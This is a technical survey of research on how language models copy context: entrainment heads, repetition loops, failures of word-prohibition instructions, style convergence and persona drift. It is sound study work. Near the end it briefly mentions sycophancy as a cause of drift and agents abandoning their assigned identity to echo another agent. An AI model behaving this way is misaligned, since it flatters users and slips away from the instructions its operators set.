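Mentioning the planted token in the context normally raised its logit by 4.24, but by only 0.14 with the heads switched off. In the example with the false statement that Moscow is the capital of Germany, followed by a question about Nigeria, switching off the heads moved "Berlin" from second place to 53rd and "Moscow" from fourth to 68th.

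In the last row, the right answer led by more with the heads off than it does in the intact model without any distracting context. The search rewards a larger lead without limit, so it can also select heads that only suppress the right answer. Accuracy on two other tasks, correcting spelling and translating from examples, fell by at most three percentage points. However, Niu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the top three tokens, which could hide some damage.

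Liu and Chu changed the search for their study of whole sentences. Theirs largely stops once the model prefers its own no-context answer to the context sentence, and it penalises changes to what the model predicts without context. They ran it for 16 relations in each of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also defined a shared set for each model, consisting of the heads that at least 8 of its 16 searches had switched off. These made up 2% to 4% of all heads. The averages across the six models were:

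| Heads switched off | Entrainment (log probability per token) | Accuracy, no context | Accuracy, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random set, same size as shared set | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Set for the relation in question | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared set | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

Switching off the relation's own heads removed nearly all the entrainment, but also lowered accuracy on questions without context by 6.8 points. Switching off the shared heads removed slightly less than half the entrainment and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, a smaller drop than switching off random heads caused. With the shared heads off, appearing in the context still made each token of a sentence about three times as probable, compared with 7.5 times with them on.

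The context normally lowered the models' accuracy by 16.8 points. With the relation's own heads switched off, it still lowered accuracy by 8.6 points (the gap between the last two columns), although the models were hardly more likely to repeat the context sentence than if they had never seen it. Either distraction has causes besides entrainment, or the ablation itself made the models easier to distract.

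### Whether each relation has its own heads

Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation, because each search returned a different set. They also noticed some overlap between the sets, which Zheng and Shi examined more closely using Llama-3.1-8B and 19 relations. In their main tests, Zheng and Shi switched off 80 heads, or 7.8% of the total. They measured recovery, which is the increase in the right answer's lead divided by the amount the distracting fact had reduced it. A recovery of 1 means the lead is as large as it was without the fact.

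Ablating the heads found by a search on all the relations together gave an average recovery of 1.46. Ablating those found by a search on the tested relation alone did no better, at 1.40. Both figures exceed 1, so these ablations also did more than undo the effect of the context. Ablating random sets of heads had almost no effect or a negative one.

Zheng and Shi point out that 75 of the 80 heads from the combined search also turned up in at least one single-relation search, but 19 random sets of 80 heads would together include about 63 of those 80. The average overlap is stronger evidence, because a single-relation set shared about 33 heads with the combined set, compared with 6 expected by chance. The heads that single-relation searches found most often had a recovery of 1.35 by themselves, while rarely found heads had a recovery of only 0.08.

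Each set still worked best on the relation it came from, and slightly better on related ones (such as two kinds of part and whole) than on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi conclude that a shared core of heads produces most of the effect and that each search also finds some heads specific to its relation. The combined set also did less harm to the model's answers to ordinary questions, perhaps because a search on one relation picks up heads that the model needs to recall that kind of fact. They found the same overall pattern in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

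This seems to conflict with Liu and Chu's finding that shared heads were much less effective than relation-specific ones. The number of heads may explain the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, 2% to 4% of the heads is 20 to 41, and Zheng and Shi's combined search achieved a recovery of only 0.21 with 20 heads but 0.72 with 40. The two studies also measure different things, so only a comparison of equally large sets on the same prompts could show whether the findings conflict.

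### Neurons that respond to repetition

Feed-forward layers consist of neurons, small units that each produce a single number. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 of them, so switching off neurons allows finer control than switching off heads. Hiraoka and Inui proposed a way to find "repetition neurons", and Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, used it to compare these neurons with induction heads. They had the model generate 1,000 texts that fell into repetition and marked where it began. For each neuron n they then calculated:

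Δₙ = average activation over the next 30 tokens − average activation over the previous 30 tokens

The neurons with the largest differences count as repetition neurons. This ranking doesn't establish that they cause repetition, because a neuron could become active in response to repetition without causing it.

Doan and colleagues tested repetition neurons and induction heads on artificial classification tasks. After ten labelled examples, the model had to classify a sequence as patterned (such as "XHXH") or not (such as "ZEWF"). They measured recall, the share of patterned sequences that the model labelled correctly. Across five tasks, switching off 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers lowered recall by 2 to 7 percentage points, while switching off 250 in the last layers lowered it by 38 to 68 points. Switching off 31 induction heads, 3% of the total, lowered it by 53 to 77 points.

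These drops overstate how much ability the model lost. With the induction heads off, it labelled more of the unpatterned sequences correctly, so it had partly shifted towards giving that label. Across both kinds of sequence, which were equally common in each task, accuracy fell by 19 to 31 points.

When Doan and colleagues switched off the induction heads and the late repetition neurons together, recall fell by more than 90% in three of the five tasks. They interpret this as a cascade in which the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons. But if the two worked only as a cascade, switching off either one would do as much damage as switching off both. The extra damage from switching off both suggests that they also work in parallel. To test for a cascade, one could switch off the heads and measure whether the neurons become less active.

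Doan and colleagues also tested the heads and neurons on 100 texts in which greedy decoding had led to repetition, switching them off at the point where it began. Removing the late neurons reduced repetition by up to 40%. Removing 3% of the induction heads reduced it sharply, but removing more brought some of it back, and removing random heads also reduced it somewhat. The middle-layer neurons were the best target because removing them reduced repetition with little harm to learning from examples. In translation without examples, removing 250 of them changed BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by less than one point, while removing the late neurons lowered it by 6 to 12 points.

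### Features that make a model repeat itself

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to express a model's internal vector x as a sum of a few more meaningful parts, called features:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ(x), which is zero for most features at any moment. The vector b is constant. Adding a multiple of dᵢ to x strengthens the feature, and subtracting one weakens it.

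Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used existing autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first looked for the layers that most favoured another "Jack" after "He hit Jack Jack Jack". In those layers they turned up each feature in turn, let the model answer questions and gave the text a repeat score, roughly the share of its words that occur more than once. If the score reached 0.4, they classed the feature as a repetition feature. The table shows the scores for layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B when they changed all its repetition features at once:

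| Questions | Unchanged | Other features turned up | Repetition features turned up | Repetition features turned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for lists | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Academic questions | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Everyday questions | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

The contrast between the middle two columns results partly from how the features were selected. Yao and colleagues chose the repetition features because turning them up raised the score, and they drew the other features from those that had failed the same test. The last column is more informative because the selection did not guarantee that turning the features down would reduce repetition. Repetition fell clearly only for lists, which had the most to begin with.

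Many of the features that recurred across the three sets of questions involved names, times or mathematics, which suggests a simpler explanation for some of the results. Turning up a feature for names makes the model more likely to produce names at every step, so the text may repeat itself even if the feature plays no part in ordinary loops. The score also counts common words such as "the", so a small decrease doesn't necessarily mean fewer loops.

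### Induction heads as the cause of loops

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) attribute endless repetition to induction heads alone in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. They asked five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. For counts above 8, they wrote the first eight copies into the answer. The models mostly produced too many copies, and overshot by more as the requested number grew.

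To measure the role of induction heads, they used activation patching. They took a sequence in which a pair of random tokens should recur, replaced the second token of the pair and put each head's original output back in turn. A head's importance I is the share of the token's lost logit that this restores. They classed the top 2% of heads as induction heads and defined a "toxicity ratio":

τ = Σ |I| over induction heads / Σ |I| over all heads

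A model's state is labeled "toxic" when τ is at least 0.65. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, τ rose steeply while the model repeated a token, but stayed fairly low on ordinary benchmark questions.

A high τ suggests that induction heads are mainly responsible for producing the repeated tokens. It doesn't explain why the model fails to stop, because a model that repeats a token 100 times on request would presumably have a high τ too. Wang and colleagues reject miscounting as an explanation because most errors were overshoots, but miscounting can also produce errors mostly in one direction. They also found that models often stopped too early when the token was rare.

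Their theoretical argument also has a gap. They try to prove that a high τ forces the entropy of the next-token distribution to collapse, meaning that nearly all the probability goes to one token. The proof assumes the entropy starts at its maximum, as if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely, but in their own measurements it started far lower, at 4.8.

The proposed remedy, descaling, divides each induction head's output at step t of the answer by log(t + c), with c = 2. The heads keep 91% of their strength at the first step, 22% at step 100 and 16% at step 512. Wang and colleagues write that the model then accurately follows requests for up to 512 repetitions, but in their table the model asked for 512 copies produced 118.9 on average. Dividing by t instead gave 186.7, and halving the heads' output didn't stop the repetition at all. Descaling does prevent the endless loop, and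 perplexity rose only from 2.21 to 2.25. But the divisor grows with the length of the answer whether or not the text repeats, so descaling would also weaken the heads when an exact quotation is needed late in a long answer.

### Two kinds of loop

In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon argue that repetition has more than one cause. They gave Pythia-1.4B the openings of 16,000 ordinary sentences, and 82% of them led to a loop under greedy decoding. For each natural loop, they made a second prompt containing only the looping passage, written twice. The model then produced the same loop, so any difference inside the model had to come from the prompt, not the output.

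In natural loops, the looping tokens had a high probability from the first pass, but in the copied examples their probability started much lower and jumped after the second copy. To compare the heads, Mahaut and Franzon trained a map from each head's output to next-token predictions, much like the tuned lens, and checked whether the head's output favoured the token that continued the loop or that token's strongest competitor.

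Two heads, in layers 4 and 9, promoted the loop under both conditions. One in layer 8 did so only in natural loops, and one in layer 10 only after copied examples. Most of the other heads also promoted the loop slightly in natural loops. After copied examples, most were neutral, but a few counteracted the loop, more strongly with each pass. Mahaut and Franzon do not settle what role these few heads play, but copy suppression would produce the same pattern.

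The disagreement with Wang and colleagues may be smaller than it seems, because the two studies examined different situations. A request to repeat a token, with eight copies already in the context, closely resembles the prompts with copied examples. Induction heads could dominate there without being the main cause of natural loops. They may still contribute once a natural loop has started. The two shared heads became active in natural loops only when the context contained two copies of the passage, as it does from the start in the other prompts. But their contribution declined over the following passes, so they don't seem to sustain the loop by themselves.

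Mahaut and Franzon read the heads' outputs without switching the heads off, so their results don't establish what causes either kind of loop. Doan and colleagues' ablations provide some causal evidence for the natural kind. Removing induction heads sharply reduced the repetition, which supports Wang and colleagues. Removing random heads had a smaller effect, which fits Mahaut and Franzon's finding that many heads contribute. Switching off the layer 8 and layer 10 heads separately under both conditions would be a more direct test, since each should matter for only one kind of loop.

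The result may also depend on model size. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model Mahaut and Franzon tested, the same two heads dominated under both conditions. The 6.9-billion-parameter model resembled the 1.4-billion one, but they ran it at reduced numerical precision and treat those results with caution.

### Damage and compensation

Setting a head's output to zero can harm functions unrelated to copying. When Liu and Chu did this to random sets of 2% to 4% of the heads, accuracy fell by 4.1 points. Doan and colleagues saw broken output from Llama-3.1-8B when they removed more induction heads, and broken text may count as less repetitive without being better. Zheng and Shi also tried activation patching, replacing the shared heads' outputs with those from the prompt without the distracting fact, and this still reduced entrainment.

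McDougall and colleagues measured how attention heads compensate when others are ablated. They used sentences that mention John and Mary and then break off after words like "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". In GPT-2 Small, three heads copy the name "John" to the output. When the team ablated all three, later heads made up for part of the loss. Two copy-suppression heads accounted for 39% of this repair, because they no longer had a copied name to suppress. If copying adds 3 to the logit of "John" and suppression subtracts 1, for example, removing the copying heads lowers the logit by only 2. Other heads, which had contributed little before, started to promote the correct name.

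Compensation mainly distorts tests of one head at a time. Differentiable masking can switch off a head together with its backups, which may be why Niu and colleagues got better results with it than with an earlier method that scored heads individually. Compensation may also explain why Zheng and Shi's recovery doubled when they went from 40 heads to 80.

Most of these experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and all of them required access to the model's internal values, so users of closed models can't run them. The prompts were mostly artificial. Zheng and Shi allowed only single-token answers and did not determine whether the same heads promote copying from long documents.

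## Tests of instructions that forbid a word

An instruction such as "Do not say honey" puts "honey" into the context. In experiments by Niu and colleagues, mentioning a random word raised its logit by about 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. If a forbidden word gets the same boost, the prohibition has to lower its logit by more than 4 to make the word less likely than if the prompt had never mentioned it. Copying the forbidden word goes against the user's wishes, so a prohibition can help distinguish copying from doing what the user wants, whereas a good answer to a request for a quotation could result from either. Scoring the answer only requires checking for one word.

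A model may produce the forbidden word because it is the natural answer, so a fair test compares the results with those from the same prompt without the instruction. This comparison measures only the net effect of mentioning the word and prohibiting it. Separating the two effects would require a third prompt that mentions the word neutrally.

### Semantic pressure

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana compared how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, answered 2,500 prompts with and without an instruction forbidding a word. Each prompt has one natural answer, and the set covers idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts, everyday knowledge and surreal scenes. Rana included a prompt only if another language model, which didn't see the intended answer, gave the same one. Every prompt asked for exactly one English word, and the second version added an instruction such as "Do not use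 the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer." Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the instruction, 40,000 in total, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9.

Semantic pressure is the probability that the model would answer with the forbidden word if nothing forbade it:

P₀ = Σᵥ P(v) · P(the word ends after v)

The sum runs over the word's spellings v, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", with and without a leading space. The second factor excludes longer words such as "Parisian".

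With the instruction in place, answers contained the forbidden word more often when the pressure was higher. Rana fitted a logistic curve to the 40,000 answers:

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 · P₀))

At a pressure of 0.1, the exponent is 2.95 − 0.276 = 2.674, and the curve gives 1/(1 + 14.5), or 6.5%. At a pressure of 0.9, the exponent is 0.466, and the curve gives 1/(1 + 1.59), or 38.6%. The table compares the curve at the middle of each range with the observed rates:

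| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Curve at the midpoint | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 10.7% | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 17.2% | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 26.5% | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 38.6% | 43.9% |

The midpoints probably explain the mismatch in the first and last rows. Qwen's pressure was rarely intermediate, so the average pressures in those rows should be closer to 0 and 1, where the curve gives 5.0% and 45.3%. The curve is less convincing in the middle, because the observed rate barely changed between 0.4 and 0.8 and then doubled. Individual prompts also varied widely, so the pressure on a single prompt poorly predicts whether the instruction will fail.

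The rates probably overstate how often such instructions fail in ordinary use. A model asked to name the capital of France in one word, without using "Paris", must either break the prohibition or answer the question badly.

### How much the instruction lowers the probability

Rana classed a prompt as a failure if greedy decoding produced the forbidden word despite the instruction, which happened for 624 of the 2,500 prompts. The suppression is the word's probability without the instruction minus its probability with it. In the table, the last column averages successes and failures, weighted by their numbers:

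| Semantic pressure | Suppression in successes | Suppression in failures | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.41 | −0.01 |
| 0.8 or higher | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

Failures show less suppression than successes partly because of how failure is defined. Suppose two words each start with a probability of 0.95, and the instruction lowers one to 0.6 and the other to 0.1. Greedy decoding still produces the first word, so that prompt counts as a failure with a suppression of 0.35, while the other counts as a success with a suppression of 0.85. Failures would therefore show less suppression even if the strength of suppression varied at random between prompts.

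Rana acknowledges this but argues that the definition doesn't account for the size of the gap, or for the negative value at low pressure. The claim about the negative value seems too strong. A word with a probability below 0.2 is seldom the model's top choice, so its probability nearly always has to rise for greedy decoding to pick it. Greedy decoding did pick the word for 62 of the 1,004 low-pressure prompts, and that count is more informative than the negative value.

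The averages over all prompts avoid the problem because they include every prompt regardless of the outcome. The instruction lowered the word's probability by 56 percentage points on average when the model was likely to use it, but raised the probability by about 0.7 points on average when the model was unlikely to.

### Does naming the word cause the failure?

A popular explanation for these failures is priming, which means that naming a word makes the model think of it and then say it. Rana tested two possible signs of priming and, unlike in the first version of the paper, also counted how often they occurred in successes:

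| Sign of priming | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction raised the word's probability | 27.2% | 12.8% |
| The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" | 89.6% | 92.6% |

The attention pattern was slightly more common in successes than in failures, so it can't explain why the instruction failed, although it looks like strong evidence for priming if one considers only the failures. The first sign, an increase in the word's probability, does distinguish the two groups, though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for failure. The instruction raised the word's probability in 170 failures and about 240 successes, so these prompts failed about 41% of the time, compared with 22% for the rest.

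In another 40% of failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to prevent the word. In the remaining 33%, it had little effect. Weak suppression therefore describes most failures better than priming does. Still, mentioning the word could raise its logit in every prompt, and this effect would be hidden whenever the prohibition lowered the logit by more.

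The latest version also corrects other errors. Rana had originally left out the chat template, counted some spellings twice in the pressure measure, and reused internal values that earlier patches had altered. Rana reran all the experiments with these fixes, so figures from the first version are out of date.

### Where successes and failures diverge

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, which Rana numbers from 0 to 27. The logit lens showed a probability near zero for the forbidden word up to layer 21. The probabilities for successes and failures then diverged between layers 22 and 27. For high-pressure prompts without the instruction, the word's first token reached a probability of 0.93 in successes and 0.94 in failures. With the instruction, it ended at 0.22 in successes and 0.86 in failures.

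Direct logit attribution gives the last layer's contributions to the token's logit for these high-pressure prompts. With the instruction, the layer's feed-forward part added 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures, while its attention heads subtracted 1.2 and 0.8, respectively. The feed-forward difference is larger, but it may partly reflect what attention heads had supplied earlier.

Rana then used activation patching on 250 prompts, half of them failures. At the position where the answer begins, Rana replaced the residual stream after one layer with its value from the run without the instruction. Before layer 18 this had almost no effect, since later attention heads could still read the instruction from other positions. Patching after later layers changed the word's probability as follows:

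| Patched after layer | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 23 | +0.01 to +0.06 | −0.05 to −0.14 |
| 24 or 25 | +0.02 to +0.07 | −0.14 to −0.15 |
| 26 or 27 | +0.24 to +0.38 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

A patch after layer 27 always restores the original probability, because no layers remain to change it. The largest effect in successes, +0.38, is therefore only their average suppression. In successes, the model still suppressed the word almost fully after a patch at layer 25, so the last two layers can apply most of the suppression. In failures, the extra support for the word was largely in place by layer 23.

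The negative values for failures don't mean that the instruction usually made the word more likely when it failed. Rana chose roughly equal numbers of prompts from each range of pressure to cover all levels. High-pressure prompts made up 70% of all failures but only about a fifth of the patched failures. When the instruction failed on these prompts, it still lowered the word's probability on average.

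### Text between the instruction and the answer

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prohibition weakens when other text follows it. The title refers to psychology experiments in which people told not to think of a white bear thought of it more. A typical prompt asks for a text about farm animals, forbids "sheep", and continues with a sentence about cows and pigs. The added text was on-topic prose, grammatical filler with little content, or a restatement of the surrounding text, and was up to 1,024 tokens long. The researchers measured the forbidden word's probability in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, without generating any answers.

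Their measure of "rebound" is:

rebound = log₂ P(word) − average log₂ P(word) after the longest added texts

A rebound of one bit means that the word is twice as probable as in the baseline. Averaged over all lengths, with negative values counted as zero, four of the models had these rebounds in bits:

| Model | On-topic text | Filler | Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
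| Qwen3-14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| BLOOM-560M | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Mann and colleagues conclude that on-topic text causes the strongest rebound, but by this measure it did so in only five of the nine models. Rebound fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the added texts in every case except GPT-OSS-20B with restatements, which showed no rebound. These results suggest that rebound does not intensify with longer text, contrary to what the paper says.

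The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. All the prompts behind these figures contain the prohibition, so a positive rebound means only that the word is more likely soon after its mention than many tokens later. Ordinary contextual entrainment that fades with distance would produce the same result. The word might still be less likely than it would be without the instruction. Mann and colleagues also define a score that compares each prompt with a neutral one of equal length, which would be a better test, but they base their main findings on the rebound measure.

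Rebound also tended to last longer in models that were more sensitive to framing, meaning that they rated neutral and negative continuations about the same concept more differently. The correlation was about 0.44, which could easily arise by chance with only nine models.

Switching off each attention head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct in turn showed that about 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the effect. The strongest suppressors were mostly in layers 8 to 13 of 32, and the strongest amplifiers in layers 12 to 17. Some of the suppressors may be copy-suppression heads, like the one McDougall and colleagues studied in GPT-2.

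This seems to conflict with Rana, who found the divergence in the last few layers and no difference in attention. But the heads in the middle layers may act through later layers, which ablation would detect and the logit lens could miss. Rana also averaged attention over all heads, which could hide a few important ones. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found such a case in Llama-3.1-8B. Average attention to a concept was slightly lower when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt requested it, but one head in layer 14 attended to it much more.

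Mann and colleagues write that models become more likely to produce a word after being told not to mention it. But Rana compared prompts with and without the instruction and found this effect for only 16% of the prompts.

### Longer answers and newer models

Results from one 7-billion-parameter model can't establish how often prohibitions fail in larger models, in models that reason before answering, or in answers longer than a word. The important layers may also differ in models with a different architecture or training. Other researchers have tested some of these cases but did not measure semantic pressure in the same way.

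Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, among them GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt asked for a short text that followed one to 12 rules, and a program checked the results. When the only rule was to avoid a particular word, the models complied 98% of the time. With eight or more rules, they still followed this one 87% of the time, and compliance declined more slowly than for any of the other 35 kinds of rule. Some of the failures may not be real, because the program sometimes scored a model's reasoning along with its answer, and reasoning about a forbidden word is likely to mention it.

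These figures are hard to compare with the 44% violation rate in Qwen because Vasileva didn't measure how often the models would have used the words without the instruction. If a word would have appeared in only 2% of essays, a model could reach 98% compliance without suppressing it.

The party game Taboo provides a harder test, since players have to describe a word without using the words most closely associated with it. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) tested two open models on 194 Italian cards, and also counted any word that shared a root with a forbidden word as a violation. With no prohibition, only 34% of Gemma-3-4B's descriptions and 25% of GPT-OSS-20B's followed the rules. When the prompt listed the forbidden words, the figures rose to 91% and 72%. These models could use up to 30 words, so they had more ways than Qwen to avoid the forbidden ones.

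With reasoning turned on, GPT-OSS-20B followed the rules 97% of the time and never used a forbidden word in its exact form. Reasoning may not be the only cause, because Candussio and colleagues applied a repetition penalty only in those runs, to prevent loops. Such a penalty lowers the scores of tokens already in the context, which in common implementations includes the prompt, where the forbidden words appeared.

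### Writing the instruction

The Taboo results are strong evidence against a general rule of never naming forbidden words. Candussio and colleagues also tried leaving the words out of the prompt and suppressing them inside Gemma by steering sparse autoencoder features. Only 56% of those descriptions followed the rules, far fewer than with a plain list in the prompt. Naming a word seems most useful when the model would otherwise be likely to use it. Rana's low-pressure results suggest that listing words the model would rarely use has little benefit and may occasionally lead it to use one of them.

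Rana suggests forbidding a whole category ("Do not mention any cities") or describing the word indirectly, but tested neither. Ramnauth and Scassellati tested indirect descriptions. For example, when they asked for a description of an arctic environment, they forbade any mention of "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" instead of naming the white bear. Across 17 concepts, Llama-3.1-8B named the concept in 10% of its answers without a prohibition and in none when the concept was forbidden, either by name or by description. However, they excluded answers that broke the prohibition from some analyses, and if they did so here, the rate under a prohibition would be zero however the model answered.

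Both kinds of prohibition also made the answers slightly, and equally, closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers given without an instruction. Information about the concept could still be read from inside the model, though less clearly than when the prompt asked for the concept. Leaving out the name therefore doesn't remove the idea from the context.

Telling the model what to do instead of what to avoid may work better, but the evidence is mixed. *AGENTS.md* files contain standing instructions for coding agents, and *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) compares ways of wording them. In two of four combinations of agent and model (one with Claude Sonnet 5), the agents followed prohibitions significantly less often than direct instructions. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports a pattern similar to semantic pressure. Models followed more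 than 99% of coding rules that matched their habits, and compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that went against those habits.

Some of the effects attributed to negative wording may come from other differences between instructions. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested instructions that required an exact count. One version with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 points compared with a positive version, but another version with "avoid" had almost no effect. Merely naming the target later in a positive instruction lowered compliance by 18.2 points.

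*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends stating the desired result first and keeping "do not" for firm limits. For example, asking for three bullets of under 20 words each gives the model a clearer target than "Do not make the answer verbose". The tutorial is not an experiment, but its advice fits these results reasonably well. When a word must never appear, a program can search the finished answer for it and ask for another version. Blocking the word's tokens during generation is stricter but can also block many other tokens. One Taboo card forbade a phrase containing the Italian words for "for" and "the", and blocking every token that shared their opening letters removed 2,171 tokens from Gemma's vocabulary.

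## Comparisons of a model's style with the style of its conversation

A program can find a forbidden word in an answer by searching for it, but it can't tell from any single word whether the answer has taken on the style of the conversation. Matching the other speaker's style isn't necessarily a fault, since people also do it, mostly without noticing. Linguists call this convergence. Finding out whether a model does it too much requires comparing the model with a person in the same conversation.

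### Models in place of a human speaker

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026) replaced one speaker in two-person conversations with a language model. The conversations came from film scripts, interviews on the American radio network NPR, and everyday dialogues written by learners of English. The model wrote the sixth turn and every second turn after it, so it always had at least five earlier turns to read, and each of its replies could be compared with the original speaker's. The sixteen models were eight pretrained Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions.

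Blevins and colleagues compared each reply with the turn just before it. They looked at its length, its use of nine classes of function words (such as pronouns and articles), the names it repeated, and its token novelty, which is the share of its distinct tokens that were not in the previous turn:

novelty = 1 − (distinct tokens in both turns) / (distinct tokens in the reply)

Suppose one speaker asks, "Would you like honey on your toast?" Leaving out punctuation, the reply "Yes, I would like honey" has five distinct tokens, three of them from the question, so its novelty is 40%. "No, just butter" has a novelty of 100%. Lower novelty means more convergence. These are the averages for people and for the largest model of each family:

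| Source of the reply | Everyday dialogues | Film scripts | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speaker | 75.7% | 75.6% | 58.6% |
| Random human turn | 78.9% | 79.0% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, pretrained | 67.6% | 67.5% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 73.0% | 69.8% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, pretrained | 68.7% | 65.5% | 51.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 76.1% | 71.8% | 68.0% |

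The models' replies had significantly lower novelty than people's in 38 of 48 comparisons, which covered 16 models on three collections. The 38 included all 24 comparisons for pretrained models but only 14 of the 24 for instruction-tuned ones. However, instruction-tuned models repeated more names than pretrained models did. In the everyday dialogues, the overlap in names was 6.7% for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, 2.0% for the pretrained version and 1.5% for people.

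The effect of model size is doubtful. Blevins and colleagues write that larger models converge less, but none of their 24 correlations between size and convergence was significant, and each used only eight models.

Some of the low novelty may also come from plain wording. A reply made of common words such as "you" and "the" shares tokens with almost any turn. The random baseline doesn't correct for this because it consists of human turns. Pairing the models' own replies with random turns would correct for it. Blevins and colleagues noticed a similar problem with quantifiers, words such as "some" and "many". The largest pretrained Llama model used few quantifiers whether or not the previous turn had any. Since most turns contain none, this made the model seem to match people's quantifiers too closely.

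Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used a measure that subtracts the speaker's usual rate:

convergence = P(reply has the word | previous turn has it) − P(reply has the word)

Blevins applied this measure to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In 5,000 English conversations, the average score across 100 common nouns was 0.442 for ChatGPT and 0.141 for its users. At a score of 0.442, a noun that occurs in 5% of all replies would occur in about 49% of replies to messages containing it. In two collections of conversations between people, the scores were between 0.10 and 0.13.

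Nouns are a poor test of style, though, since an answer to a question about a contract almost has to use the word "contract". Function words depend less on the topic, and for them the difference was smaller (0.068 for ChatGPT and 0.035 for users). ChatGPT converged more than its users in all eight languages that Blevins examined. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are now old. Convergence from one turn to the next did not consistently rise or fall over the conversation, but a model that keeps adapting at a steady rate can still end up far from its initial style.

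### Drift over a conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots keep following their system prompt, the instruction placed before the first message, in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as one to reply in French and one to sound joyful. To test the first bot at a given round, they replaced the other bot's latest message with a fixed question, such as what it does in London as a tourist. A program then scored the answer. If the prompt was to reply in French, the score was the probability that the answer was in French.

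Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and less. It also began to follow the other bot's instruction, having seen only the messages written under it. *Echoing* (2025) describes a similar failure between AI agents, in which an agent abandons its assigned identity for that of its partner.

Li and colleagues proposed that attention to the system prompt decays. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so the system prompt has to share attention with more tokens as the conversation grows. If all tokens received equal weight, a 100-token system prompt would get 10% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 2.5% in one of 4,000. But in the head they plotted from the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the prompt's share stayed almost flat while the bot was writing and dropped between turns. They say their evidence shows only that drift and attention decay occur together.

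They also developed a remedy, split-softmax, which increases the instruction's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. At k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32%. The bot then followed its instruction better but was somewhat less accurate on general exam questions. Extra attention might help even if attention decay didn't cause the drift, because a stronger instruction can also outweigh imitation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still cites attention decay as a likely contributor and adds that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, may make drift worse.

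*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures models' drift away from a persona they acquire in training. A chatbot with this persona replies that it has no personal preferences when asked for its favorite programming language. Ding and colleagues used three real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The main session had 9,643 turns, but the excerpts they gave the models were apparently only about 30,000 characters long. After giving a model an excerpt, they asked it an unrelated question, recorded the answer and discarded that branch of the conversation so that the question couldn't affect later measurements.

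Their main measure uses five questions about coding, including the one about a favorite language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer from 0 (an unhedged personal claim) to 3 (the standard assistant manner). As a control, the models answered the same questions after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the average grade after filler minus the average grade after the session:

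| Model | After filler | After the session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
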